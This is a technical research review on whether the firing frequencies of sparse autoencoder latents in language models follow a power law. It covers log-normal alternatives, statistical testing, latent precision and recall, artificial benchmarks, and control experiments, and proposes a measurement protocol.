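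where $\mu$ is the average log frequency, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $z(q)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that a share $q$ of values exceed. With 16,384 latents and $\sigma = 1.22$, the slope between ranks 100 and 10,000 is 0.74, exactly the figure for the smaller of the two SAEs. But the curve steepens on the way. Its average slope is 0.51 between ranks 100 and 1,000 and 0.97 between ranks 1,000 and 10,000. A power law would have the same slope in both ranges, so a comparison of the two halves is more informative than $R^2$ for the whole.

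The same log-normal also nearly matches the other SAE's slope. If $\sigma$ is 1.2 for both, the slope over those ranks is 0.73 with 16,384 latents and 0.58 with 32,768. The measured slopes are 0.74 and 0.57. The larger dictionary has a shallower slope because the same ranks end earlier on its curve, before it has steepened much. Zipf-Mandelbrot curves with $s = 1$, by contrast, need very different offsets to match the two slopes.

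One adjustable number matches two measurements here, which is encouraging but far from proof. The two SAEs may also differ in layer or L0. Michaud and colleagues plot both curves, and measuring their slopes over shorter ranges of ranks would quickly show whether the curves steepen as a log-normal predicts.

A log-normal also needs no special explanation for the flattened top. With $\sigma = 1.22$ and 16,384 latents, L0 can reach a few hundred before the most common latent would have to fire on more than 100% of tokens. The limit on L0 is far lower under a pure Zipf law.

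The next table shows maximum-likelihood fits of a power law to this log-normal, with the cutoff fixed at each of three ranks. The last column gives the value of $D$ that true power-law data would exceed one time in ten.

| Latents included | Estimated $s$ | Standard error | $D$ from the fitted law | $D$ needed to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Top 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
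| Top 10,000 | 1.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The estimates range from 0.39 to 1.11, although the latents and their frequencies are the same in every row. Each standard error is small because it assumes the power law is correct. Two studies could therefore report very different exponents, with narrow error bars, for dictionaries with identical frequency curves.

The test easily rejects the power law for the top 10,000 latents, but it has only a moderate chance of rejecting it for the top 1,000 and almost none for the top 100. The rule for choosing the cutoff favors a small $D$, so it would probably discard most of the dictionary. A dictionary with log-normal frequencies could then pass as a power law with $s$ near 0.5. A report that the frequencies "follow a power law" would need to state what share of the latents the fit includes.

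Clauset and colleagues warn that distributions which look the same over the observed range can differ enormously beyond it. This matters for estimating how many concepts an SAE has missed. Suppose concept frequencies match the smaller SAE's curve down to rank 10,000. If they continue as a power law with $s = 0.74$, the next tenfold drop in frequency adds about 21 concepts for every one already counted. If they continue as the log-normal in the table, it adds only about 0.6.

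### Looking for a hump

A histogram of log frequencies is a simpler check. A log-normal distribution peaks at the median frequency and falls off on both sides, while a power law has no such peak.

Song and colleagues counted how often each latent fires in an SAE on Pythia-160M. The distribution has a clear hump, with most latents in the middle of five frequency bands. The bands are equally wide on a logarithmic scale, each covering a factor of about 22. Under Zipf's law, each band would instead contain about 22 times as many latents as the next more frequent one. The average rank exponent implied by the counts rises from 0.66 between ranks 33 and 3,581 to 2.3 between ranks 3,581 and 13,594, and to 18 between ranks 13,594 and 16,136.

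No single power law can describe the frequencies in that dictionary. A Zipf-Mandelbrot curve cannot either, because its offset changes only the top ranks. A log-normal fits better, but not exactly. Matching the counts requires a spread $\sigma$ of about 1.5 among common latents and 2.2 among rare ones, so the distribution has a longer tail of rare latents than a log-normal. A power law could still hold among the 3,581 most common latents, but two bands are too few to check this.

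Bricken and colleagues found histograms with two peaks, which neither a power law nor a single log-normal fits well. If the peak at lower frequencies comes from training, as they think, a mixture of two distributions would be a better model.

A power law is easier to tell from a log-normal with SAE latents than with words. Nobody knows how many words an author could have used but didn't, so the low-frequency end of the word distribution is always missing. This is one reason the two are so hard to separate for words: a log-normal fitted only to common words can peak far below the frequency of the rarest observed word, where there is no data to test it. An SAE has a known number of latents, and with enough tokens one can measure how often nearly all of them fire and see whether the distribution has a peak, and where.

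### Thin counts and shared errors

Counts are also least reliable at the bottom of the curve. Peter and Søgaard used 100,000 tokens. With $s = 1$, an L0 of 256 and 65,536 latents, Zipf's law predicts about 33 firings for the least frequent latent in a sample of that size. If firings are independent, such a count typically varies by about 17% in either direction by chance.

Ranking then makes the errors look systematic. Roughly 10,000 latents in this example have expected counts between 33 and 40. By chance, a few of them would fire only about 15 times, and sorting puts those at the end of the curve, so an exact power law would seem to drop by half at the very bottom. This artificial drop would involve too few latents to explain a fall across a large part of the ranking, but it would be easy to mistake for the edge of the distribution.

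A latent that fires unusually often in the sample gets both a higher frequency and a better rank. Its point moves up and to the left, roughly along the curve, which makes the data look smoother than they are. Piantadosi's remedy for words, as *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* describes it, is to split each word's occurrences randomly between two halves of the corpus, then measure frequency in one half and rank in the other. Errors then appear as scatter, and the curve can go up as well as down. With such plots, Piantadosi found reliable structure in word frequencies that older plots had hidden.

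The method leaves less data in each half. The researchers studying child-directed speech decided against it because they would have had to drop some languages. This is less of a problem for SAEs, because running one on more text usually takes little compute.

Dividing a latent's firings at random may not make the two halves independent. A latent for a topic such as chess may fire 30 times in one article and then not at all for a million tokens. If each firing is assigned at random, each half gets about 15 firings from that article, so both counts depend on whether the sample happened to include it. Assigning whole documents to one half or the other avoids this.

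Bursts also make counts less precise than they seem. If 33 firings come from three articles, the uncertainty in the count is closer to 58% than to the 17% expected if the firings were independent.

### When observations depend on each other

*Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (Gerlach and Altmann, 2019) shows that standard tests can reject a true power law when the values are not independent. The tests assume both that the values follow the law and that they are independent. Dependent values fluctuate more than the artificial data sets used in the test, which can lead to a rejection even if the values follow the law.

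The standard test can reject a true power law when the observations depend on one another. Gerlach and Altmann generated 100,000 values from a power law with a density exponent of 1.5, in a sequence where each value depended on the one before, and the test rejected the power law almost every time. Values became effectively independent only after about 407 steps, so the sequence contained only about 245 independent observations. When Gerlach and Altmann shuffled the values and tested random samples up to that size, the rejection rate fell to 5%, as it should for a test at the 5% level.

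Their general method is to test shuffled samples of many sizes and find the size at which rejections begin. For about 60,000 earthquakes in Southern California, rejections of the usual law for magnitudes became common at around 1,000 observations. Rejecting the law would therefore be justified only if earthquakes became independent within roughly 100 events. Their estimate was 791 events, so they could not reject it. The outcome was uncertain for word frequencies in *Ulysses*. They could reject the power law for the links in an Internet network, even after allowing for dependence.

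Latents are not independent of each other. Latents split from one concept fire in the same bursts, and in a TopK SAE every latent that fires takes one of $k$ places from another. Gerlach and Altmann's method suggests a way to allow for this. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents, and a test on random samples of them starts to reject the power law when the sample size reaches 500. The rejection is then safe as long as the full dictionary is equivalent to at least 500 independent latents, or one for every 20 it contains. It is possible to judge whether that is likely without knowing the exact number.

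### How strict a test should be

Strict tests have a different problem in large dictionaries, where they can reject a power law over very small deviations. The deviation needed for rejection shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so a test can detect an error of 1% in the cumulative distribution with 10,000 latents and 0.03% with 10 million. Altmann notes in his monograph that large databases "invariably" make deviations from statistical laws significant. A test on Anthropic's largest dictionary would almost certainly reject any simple formula.

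Network researchers have argued for years about whether real networks are scale-free, meaning that the number of links per node follows a power law. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2018) applied the procedure above to 927 network data sets. Only 4% had the strongest level of evidence, which required a plausible power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, more than 50 nodes in the fitted range, and almost no cases where a rival distribution fitted better. About half (52%) met the weakest standard. In the version published in 2019, Broido and Clauset report that log-normals fit most of the networks at least as well as power laws.

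Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, reply that nobody should expect a pure power law from real data, just as nobody expects objects on Earth to move as if there were no friction. Even preferential attachment, the best-known mechanism for producing scale-free networks, does not give an exact one. They use a looser definition, in which the share of nodes with more than $k$ links is

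$$\bar{F}(k) = \ell(k)\,k^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lim_{k\to\infty}\frac{\ell(tk)}{\ell(k)} = 1 \ \text{ for every } t > 0$$

The factor $\ell(k)$ can distort the curve at any finite size, as long as it eventually changes more slowly than any power of $k$. In the notation for latents, $1/\alpha$ is the rank exponent $s$. Voitalov and colleagues estimated $1/\alpha$ with three methods that are guaranteed to converge to the right value given enough independent data, and counted a network as power-law if all three estimates were above 1/4. In their collection, 49% of the undirected networks met this standard.

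No finite amount of data can confirm or refute that a distribution meets the looser definition, as its proponents acknowledge. In one growth model, the distribution looks like a clean power law until the network has about $10^{17}$ nodes, but it has no power-law tail in the limit. The cutoff of 1/4 is also arbitrary.

The choice of threshold can also affect how many networks count as scale-free. Van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence*, imagine that every network has two layers, one scale-free and one not. Every network then counts as scale-free if the rule requires at least 50% of its layers to be scale-free, but none does if the rule requires more than 50%. A survey of SAEs across a model's layers could have the same problem.

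The looser definition cannot apply directly to firing frequencies, because it describes what happens as values grow without limit and a firing frequency cannot exceed 100%. Ranks do increase as dictionaries get larger, so the natural equivalent is $f(r) = \ell(r)\,r^{-s}$ for ever larger ranks. A fixed Zipf-Mandelbrot offset fits this form because its effect fades far down the ranking. The steep fall among the rarest latents fits only if it keeps moving further down the ranking as dictionaries get larger.

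Checking this would require dictionaries of several sizes rather than one very precise fit. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) similarly extracts smaller versions of each network by selecting nodes at random, and tests whether the distribution changes with size as a scale-free network's should. Many networks passed. For SAEs, one would have to train the smaller dictionaries separately, because the latents a small dictionary learns are broader than latents selected at random from a large one.

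Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thinks that clearer terminology could resolve much of the network dispute, and the same may be true here. Someone deciding which latents to prune may only need to know that a few fire far more often than the rest. Similarly, Clauset and colleagues say that network engineers often need to know only that a distribution has a heavy tail. But the exact shape can matter a great deal for inferring what mechanism produced the distribution, and estimates of how many concepts remain undiscovered depend on the part of the curve where a power law and a log-normal differ most.

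### A protocol for latents

The following steps adapt these methods to SAEs. Most need only the firing counts for each document, so researchers could apply them to public SAEs.

1. **Count enough firings.** A latent that fires once in a million tokens needs at least 100 million tokens for an error of about 10%, and more if it fires in bursts. Record how many documents each latent fires in, and keep dead latents in the total. Report the model, layer, SAE design, width and L0 as well.
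2. **Split the documents.** Use one random half to rank the latents and the other to measure their frequencies.
3. **Plot a histogram of log frequencies.** If it has a hump, a power law can hold only above the hump. If there are two, check whether the rarer group consists of training artifacts before fitting anything.
4. **Measure the slope in short ranges.** Ranks 100 to 300, 300 to 1,000, 1,000 to 3,000 and so on are enough to show whether the curve steadily steepens.
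5. **Fit a bounded power law by maximum likelihood.** Choose the cutoff with the smallest $D$, and report the exponent together with the number of latents and the range of frequencies it covers. Repeat the fit on random resamples of whole documents to get more realistic error bars.
6. **Test the fit and compare rivals.** Use about 2,500 artificial data sets, and compare the power law with a log-normal, a stretched exponential and a power law with an exponential cutoff. Make the comparison above the cutoff and then for the whole dictionary, where a log-normal cannot hide its peak.
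7. **Repeat the test on random samples of latents.** Report the sample size at which it begins to reject the power law, so that readers can judge whether dependence could be responsible.
8. **Repeat everything at several widths.** Keep the model, layer, text and training method the same. Since a fixed L0 and a fixed ratio of L0 to width can give different curves, try both.
9. **Report how large the deviations are.** For example, fit the law to the more common half of the latents and compare the number it predicts in the next tenfold band with the number actually there. An error of 5% would hardly affect an estimate of missing concepts, even if the p-value were tiny, while an error by a factor of 30 would make the estimate useless.

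## Whether a latent fires as often as its concept occurs

Even a perfectly measured frequency curve shows only how often latents fire. To infer how often their concepts occur, we also need each latent's recall (the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires) and precision (the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present).

Suppose a concept occurs on a share $c$ of tokens and its latent fires on a share $f$. The tokens with both make up $c \times \text{recall}$ of the text, and also $f \times \text{precision}$. Setting these equal gives

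$$f = c \cdot \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

For example, a concept that occurs on 0.1% of tokens appears 1,000 times in a million tokens. If its latent has a recall of 0.6, the latent fires on 600 of those 1,000 tokens. If its precision is 0.9, those 600 are 90% of its firings, so it fires about 667 times in all. The latent's frequency is then about 0.067%, a third lower than the concept's.

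A latent can also fire as often as its concept occurs without being accurate, because its misses and false positives can cancel out. The Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues has a precision of 0.81. If its recall were also 0.81, it would fire exactly as often as Arabic occurs, but it would miss about a fifth of the Arabic and fire on an equal amount of other text.

The calculations below that carry no source's name follow from this identity and published figures, and are not published results.

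### How errors change the slope

If recall divided by precision is the same for every latent, the whole curve moves up or down on logarithmic axes and its slope does not change. The slope changes when the ratio depends on rank. If concept frequencies are proportional to $r^{-s}$ and the ratio is proportional to $r^{-d}$, then

$$f(r) \propto r^{-s} \cdot r^{-d} = r^{-(s+d)}$$

so the measured exponent is $s + d$. This holds as long as $s + d$ is positive, because otherwise the latents would no longer be in the same order as their concepts. The table shows what it would take to turn a true exponent of 1 into some of the published ones.

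| Ratio at rank 100 | Ratio at rank 10,000 | Shift $d$ | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.14 | 1.0 | −0.43 | 0.57 |

In the last two rows, common latents would have to miss most of their concept's occurrences while rare latents catch nearly all of theirs. Absorption probably couldn't cause so large a difference.

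Errors that vary at random do less harm. Let $\rho$ be the ratio for one latent, and suppose it varies between latents in a way that has nothing to do with frequency. A latent fires at least as often as $f$ if its concept's frequency is at least $f/\rho$. Averaging over the possible values of $\rho$ gives the number of such latents:

$$N(f) = \left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{1/s} E\left[\rho^{1/s}\right]$$

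Individual latents may then be far from their correct ranks, but the exponent is still $s$, except near the ends of the curve. For studying the slope, how the errors change with frequency therefore matters much more than their average size.

### Errors measured in language models

Precision can be very low if we count every firing. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 firings of their Golden Gate Bridge latent for relevance. The strongest were essentially all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, points out that the median firing is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own ratings. It estimates, by eye from a graph, that fewer than 10% of firings are strong enough to justify calling the latent a Golden Gate Bridge latent.

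If the latent fires every time the bridge comes up but its precision is 10%, it fires ten times as often as the bridge comes up. Counting only strong firings would raise precision but lower recall, so the latent's frequency depends on the threshold. The published curves for language models mostly count every firing above zero, the threshold at which precision tends to be worst.

Recall is harder to measure, because it requires finding occurrences of the concept on which the latent did not fire. One method, suggested in the same critique, is to search a corpus for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and check how often the latent responds. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used a method that works for thousands of latents. They showed a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, asked it to write 10 similar ones, and measured the share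 that also activated the latent, which they call the latent's sensitivity.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, most of the tested latents had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 that seemed highly interpretable, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. These low scores do not seem to come from badly generated passages. Human judges could not distinguish 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent from its real examples, compared with 83% when the passages were themselves real examples.

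The correlation between sensitivity and firing frequency was only $-0.06$. If sensitivity is a good stand-in for recall, missed occurrences barely affect the slope. However, Tian and colleagues tested only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled. They excluded any latent with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, which removed the rarest ones, and any that often failed to fire on shortened versions of its own examples.

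Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and found that common latents stayed active more reliably than rare ones when a text was paraphrased. Latents that fired at least half the time almost always stayed active, with a sensitivity of 0.998 in the smallest dictionary and 0.956 in the largest. For latents that fired between 0.5% and 5% of the time, sensitivity was 0.650 in the smallest and 0.585 in the largest.

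The main cause was $k$. Raising it from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of the rarer group from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the width made almost no difference. Rarer latents tend to be only just strong enough to make the top $k$, so a small change in wording can push them out. Among latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

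If precision were the same for all latents, a fall in recall from 0.956 to 0.585 over a fiftyfold range of frequency would raise an exponent of 1 to about 1.1. Even that increase may be an overestimate. A latent that fires on 60% of inputs would pass the paraphrase test 60% of the time by chance, so very common latents have an advantage unrelated to meaning. Huang and colleagues also exclude latents that fire less than 0.5% of the time from these averages.

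The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the GPT-2 study compares a few extremely common latents with more ordinary ones. For the middle of the ranking, where most exponents come from, the near-zero correlation in Gemma Scope is probably the better guide. But both studies start from text on which the latent already fires, so they may miss whole groups of occurrences that the latent always skips, such as the Arabic prefix "al-". Neither study measures how precision changes with frequency, which matters just as much for the slope.

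### Which concepts get a latent

In Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues counted concepts independently of the SAE, but they examined whether a concept had a latent, not how often the latent fired. They chose 100 to 200 each of elements, cities, animals and foods, looking for concepts that a single unambiguous word could express and that varied widely in frequency. They estimated frequency by searching text similar to the SAE's training data for each name with a space on both sides. This gave some false positives, such as for the element lead.

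To look for a concept's latent, the researchers gave the model a phrase containing the concept and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept. They then plotted the share of concepts with a latent against concept frequency.

This share passed 50% at a concept frequency of about one in a million for the smallest dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the middle one and one in 12 million for the largest. Each threshold is just under one divided by the dictionary's number of living latents. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by that number, the three curves nearly coincided in a single S-shape on a logarithmic frequency axis.

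This is good evidence that SAEs find common concepts before rare ones. It may also be weak evidence about the exponent $s$. If a dictionary with $N$ living latents covers exactly the $N$ most common concepts, the threshold is the frequency of the concept at rank $N$. A threshold proportional to $1/N$ then implies that $s$ is near 1 between ranks of about 1 million and 12 million.

That inference depends on each new latent covering one new concept. If some new latents split concepts that already have a latent, the number of concepts covered might grow only as $N^{0.8}$, and the same thresholds would imply $s = 1.25$. Training data could also explain the pattern. Templeton and colleagues note that if a concept must appear a fixed number of times in the training data for an SAE to learn it, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of latents. Larger dictionaries trained on more text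 would then learn rarer concepts whatever the exponent.

This sample of concepts can't show the shape of the frequency curve, because that depends on how many concepts there are at each frequency, and the researchers picked theirs by hand to cover a wide range. Each concept also had to match a single word, so the result could reflect word frequency rather than concept frequency.

Latents near the threshold also seem to fire more often than the names of their concepts appear. Anthropic says only that L0 was below 300. If L0 was 100 and the 12 million living latents followed a Zipf-Mandelbrot curve with $s = 1$, even the rarest would fire on at least about 7 tokens in 12 million, whereas the names at the threshold occurred less than once in 12 million. This gap could arise because the curve falls steeply at the bottom, as other SAEs' curves do, so the rarest latents fire less often than this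 estimate. It could also arise because latents respond to much more than a name. Templeton and colleagues found that many country latents also fire when a text describes the country, which a search for its name would miss.

A later theory tries to explain why common concepts come first. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model's activations are sums of a fixed set of basic concepts. They prove that, under certain conditions, a good dictionary of size $m$ must include every concept whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

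$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant and the sum covers all concepts beyond the $m$ most common. Roughly, a concept is safe if it is common enough to stand out from everything the dictionary has no room for.

The guarantee is weak for the exponents in question. With $s > 1$, it covers a number of concepts proportional to $m^{1-1/s}$, which is about 7 times an unknown constant for $s = 1.2$ and $m = 131{,}072$ latents. For $s$ of 1 or less, the sum remains large unless the dictionary has room for nearly every concept. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that SAEs recovered far more concepts than the bound guarantees, and they do not think it is tight.

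Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a close match, by direction, in every larger dictionary. In dictionaries of 16,384 or more, latents that fired often were much more likely to have such matches. Larger dictionaries had a similar number of common latents and a longer tail of rare ones, as we would expect if they add rarer concepts. Peng and colleagues caution that dictionary size and sparsity partly determine these frequencies. They compare latents only with other latents here, so the result does not show that any latent fires as often as its concept occurs.

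Their tests with labelled words do measure recall, and show how much it can change with dictionary width. In the dictionary of 512 latents, the best latent for words starting with "a" fired on about 96% of test words starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". In the dictionary of 2,048, the best latent fired on only about 37%, because other latents fired on many of the words instead. If precision stayed the same, the latent's frequency on these words would fall by about 60%. Detection of the letter improved again in much larger dictionaries, and the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries used the same $k$ as the largest.

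SAEs can find common concepts first even when concept frequencies do not follow Zipf's law. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts. The concepts' frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.0003% to 6%, so frequency fell exponentially with rank rather than as a power law. SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents and the correct L0, still recovered almost only the most common concepts. TopK recovered 43% of all concepts, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%.

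From Anthropic's threshold, we would expect about 54%, the share of these concepts with frequencies above 1 in 3,200. TopK came fairly close, but the other designs were far below. The threshold may therefore depend on the SAE's design and on how crowded the activations are, so extrapolating it to a dictionary of a billion latents is risky. The result also shows a limit of the identity, since an SAE can have thousands of latents that match no concept well and so have no true frequency to compare with.

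### A benchmark with known frequencies

A direct comparison works best when researchers know every occurrence of every concept. *SynthSAEBench* provides this information for 16,384 artificial concepts, each with its own direction in 768-dimensional activations. About two-thirds of the concepts belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be present only when its parent is, and two children of the same parent never occur together. Weak random correlations also link the concepts. Each sample contains 34 concepts on average.

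The standard test uses SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has concepts. The benchmark paper covers five designs, each trained on 200 million samples with L0 between 15 and 45. It matches each latent to the concept with the most similar direction and compares when the two are active, using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

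The highest average F1 of any design was about 0.88, which Matryoshka SAEs reached at their best L0. Supervised probes, simple classifiers trained with the correct answers, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts. The activations therefore contained almost all the information, and the SAEs failed to extract some of it. The probes' average precision was 0.980 and their average recall 0.968, so they would underestimate how often concepts occur by only about 1%.

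F1 does not show whether a latent fires too often or too rarely, but it does limit the error. Since neither precision nor recall can exceed 1,

$$\frac{F_1}{2 - F_1} \le \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} \le \frac{2 - F_1}{F_1}$$

A latent with an F1 of 0.88 fires between 0.79 and 1.27 times as often as its concept occurs. If every latent scored 0.88, errors could shift the exponent by at most about 0.1 over a hundredfold range of ranks, which is small enough to distinguish most of the published exponents. But rare latents may score much lower even when the average is 0.88, and a latent with an F1 of 0.5 could fire three times as often as its concept occurs, or only a third as often.

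Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, so latents fired more often relative to their concepts. At an L0 of 45, this is partly unavoidable. Only 34 concepts are present on average, so even if each latent has its own concept, the latents must fire at least about a third more often in total than their concepts occur.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the same artificial data and found that a latent's direction can be a poor guide to when it fires. In most designs, F1 peaked and then fell as L0 rose, but at high L0 the latents' directions still matched the concepts' directions about as well as before. Finding the same direction in two dictionaries, as Peng and colleagues did, is therefore not enough to show that the latent fires equally often in both.

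Chanin assumes that these SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most common concepts. This is plausible given the evidence on the order in which SAEs learn concepts, but it only concerns which concepts have latents, not how often those latents fire. SynthSAEBench reports precision and recall only as averages over all latents. No published study seems to have compared an SAE's frequency curve with the true one at this scale. The closest result is from Chanin and colleagues' four-concept experiment on absorption.

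The missing comparison would be easy to make, because the benchmark already records every occurrence and every firing. Plotting recall divided by precision against each concept's true rank, on logarithmic axes, would give a line with slope $-d$. Concepts with no latent and latents with no concept would need to be counted separately, because both change the curve but don't appear in that ratio.

### Why Zipfian benchmarks are circular

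SynthSAEBench cites three works for its Zipfian default. One is Piantadosi's review of word frequencies. Another, Ayonrinde's paper, supports the assumption only if latents fire about as often as their concepts occur. The third, the quantization model, itself assumes power-law frequencies.

Researchers who find a Zipf-like curve for latents may conclude that concepts are Zipfian and build a benchmark with Zipfian concepts. If SAEs trained on that benchmark also have Zipf-like latents, it would be circular to treat the result as confirmation that latent frequencies reveal concept frequencies. Training might produce a similar curve from concepts with quite different frequencies, and a benchmark with only one shape of concept frequency curve cannot rule that out.

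The benchmark's exponent of 0.5 does not come from those three works either. Words and Ayonrinde's latents have exponents of about 1, and the quantization model requires more than 1. The actual curve must also be steeper than 0.5 in places, because a power law with that exponent falls by a factor of 128 over 16,384 ranks, while the paper gives a highest frequency of 40% and a lowest of 0.05%, a factor of 800. If the curve reaches both limits, its average exponent is about 0.69.

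None of this matters much for the benchmark's main purpose of comparing SAE designs under controlled conditions. The software also supports equal, linearly declining and uniformly random frequencies, so other researchers can change the assumption. The paper's own tests scale all the frequencies up or down together, which keeps the shape of the curve the same.

Korznikov and colleagues also justify their frequencies with measurements of latents. They spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale to reflect the long-tailed activations reported for Gemma Scope. The concept frequencies in two benchmarks are thus based on those of latents, but they have different shapes, a power law in one and an exponential in the other.

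*Beyond SAEs* (2026) has a more useful design for this question. Its artificial concepts are equally common by default, and a separate set of tests varies their frequencies using four different Zipf exponents. These tests assign ranks at random, so a concept's frequency is unrelated to its direction. If the latents' exponent followed the concepts' exponent across such tests, and the latents' frequency curve became flat when all concepts were equally common, that would be evidence that frequencies carry over from concepts to latents. If the curves were similar in every case, the SAE would be the likely cause.

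## Controls and interventions that separate the explanations

A frequency curve from one dictionary, trained on one model and one body of text, is compatible with all four explanations. To separate them, researchers need to remove or change one possible cause at a time. Several published experiments do part of this, using random networks, partly random dictionaries, repeated training runs, and codes learned from images and sound. These experiments mainly addressed other questions, but they narrow the possibilities.

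### Networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each of several Pythia models. The first was the ordinary trained model. In the second, they replaced all the learned weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the learned embeddings, which represent tokens as they enter the network. The fourth was the model before training. The fifth kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so the network's input contained no information about which token it was.

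A language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled latent, and the researchers tested how well the explanation identified the tokens on which the latent fired. In the larger models, explanations for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained one, except that the version with random embeddings was near chance. Reconstruction quality was often similar. But the random networks' latents stayed token-specific even in late layers, firing on words such as "papers" or "small".

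There is a simple reason why a random network could pass on token counts. Suppose activations are sums of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ records which directions are present and how strongly. As Heap and colleagues note, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions change but $z$ does not, so each component is present exactly as often as before. If every token starts with its own direction, each token's new direction still appears as often as the token does. Real networks also mix tokens and apply nonlinear steps, so this explanation is incomplete. In toy experiments, the output of a random two-layer network was fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely even when its input was pure noise, so random networks may also create some of this structure.

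Heap and colleagues do not report firing frequencies, but their five model versions are almost exactly the right control for this question. If random weights give the same curve as trained ones, the curve does not require learned concepts. If the curve stays steep with random weights but flattens with random embeddings, token counts are the likely cause. If it stays steep even with random embeddings, neither words nor concepts in the text can be responsible. A few latents could still fire often in that case, because the network still has information about position. For the smallest model, each version took about an hour on one GPU, so measuring the firing frequencies would take little compute.

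### Dictionaries that can barely learn

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and restricted the SAE. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder directions, so training could change how readily a latent fired but not what it responded to. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at or above 0.8.

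The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Concept detection is the accuracy of the single best latent at tasks such as identifying a text's language, where guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's output, such as a city's country, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
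|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE's latents also had almost the same interpretability score as the fully trained SAE's, 0.88 against 0.90. A latent can therefore have a convincing label even when its direction has barely moved from its random starting point. This weakens the argument that if people can name what a latent responds to, it must track one of the model's concepts.

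The only frequency data reported are the shares of latents that fired on fewer than one token in a million: 0.1% with full training, 0.5% with a frozen decoder and 1% with a frozen encoder. Nearly all latents were therefore in use in each case, but we cannot tell from these figures whether the frequency curves had the same shape. If the curve with a frozen encoder matched the curve with full training, the curve could arise without learning what each latent responds to.

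Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test on artificial data that bears on the strong version of the training view. The data contained 3,200 concepts, each present in 0.625% of samples, and each SAE had 3,200 latents. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the concepts' directions. If its latents fire when their concepts are present, they all fire about equally often, and training did not create a power law there.

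The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 concepts. BatchTopK matched only 3. Their latents must combine concepts, and nobody has published how often those latents fire. A steep frequency curve would be good evidence that training can make equally common concepts look unequally common. A flat curve would count against the strong training view, even where an SAE fails to find the right concepts.

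### Agreement between training runs

Retraining an SAE tests whether its latents are common only because of their random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions and the two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run.

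These figures depend on how researchers train the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with longer training and less with more latents or a higher $k$. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that agreement between seeds rose with training, reaching about 20% under a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9. When two runs had the same initial weights but saw the data in a different order, agreement fell to 30%. Changing the data order alone can leave most latents without a close match, so any experiment that changes the training text needs a baseline in which only the order changes.

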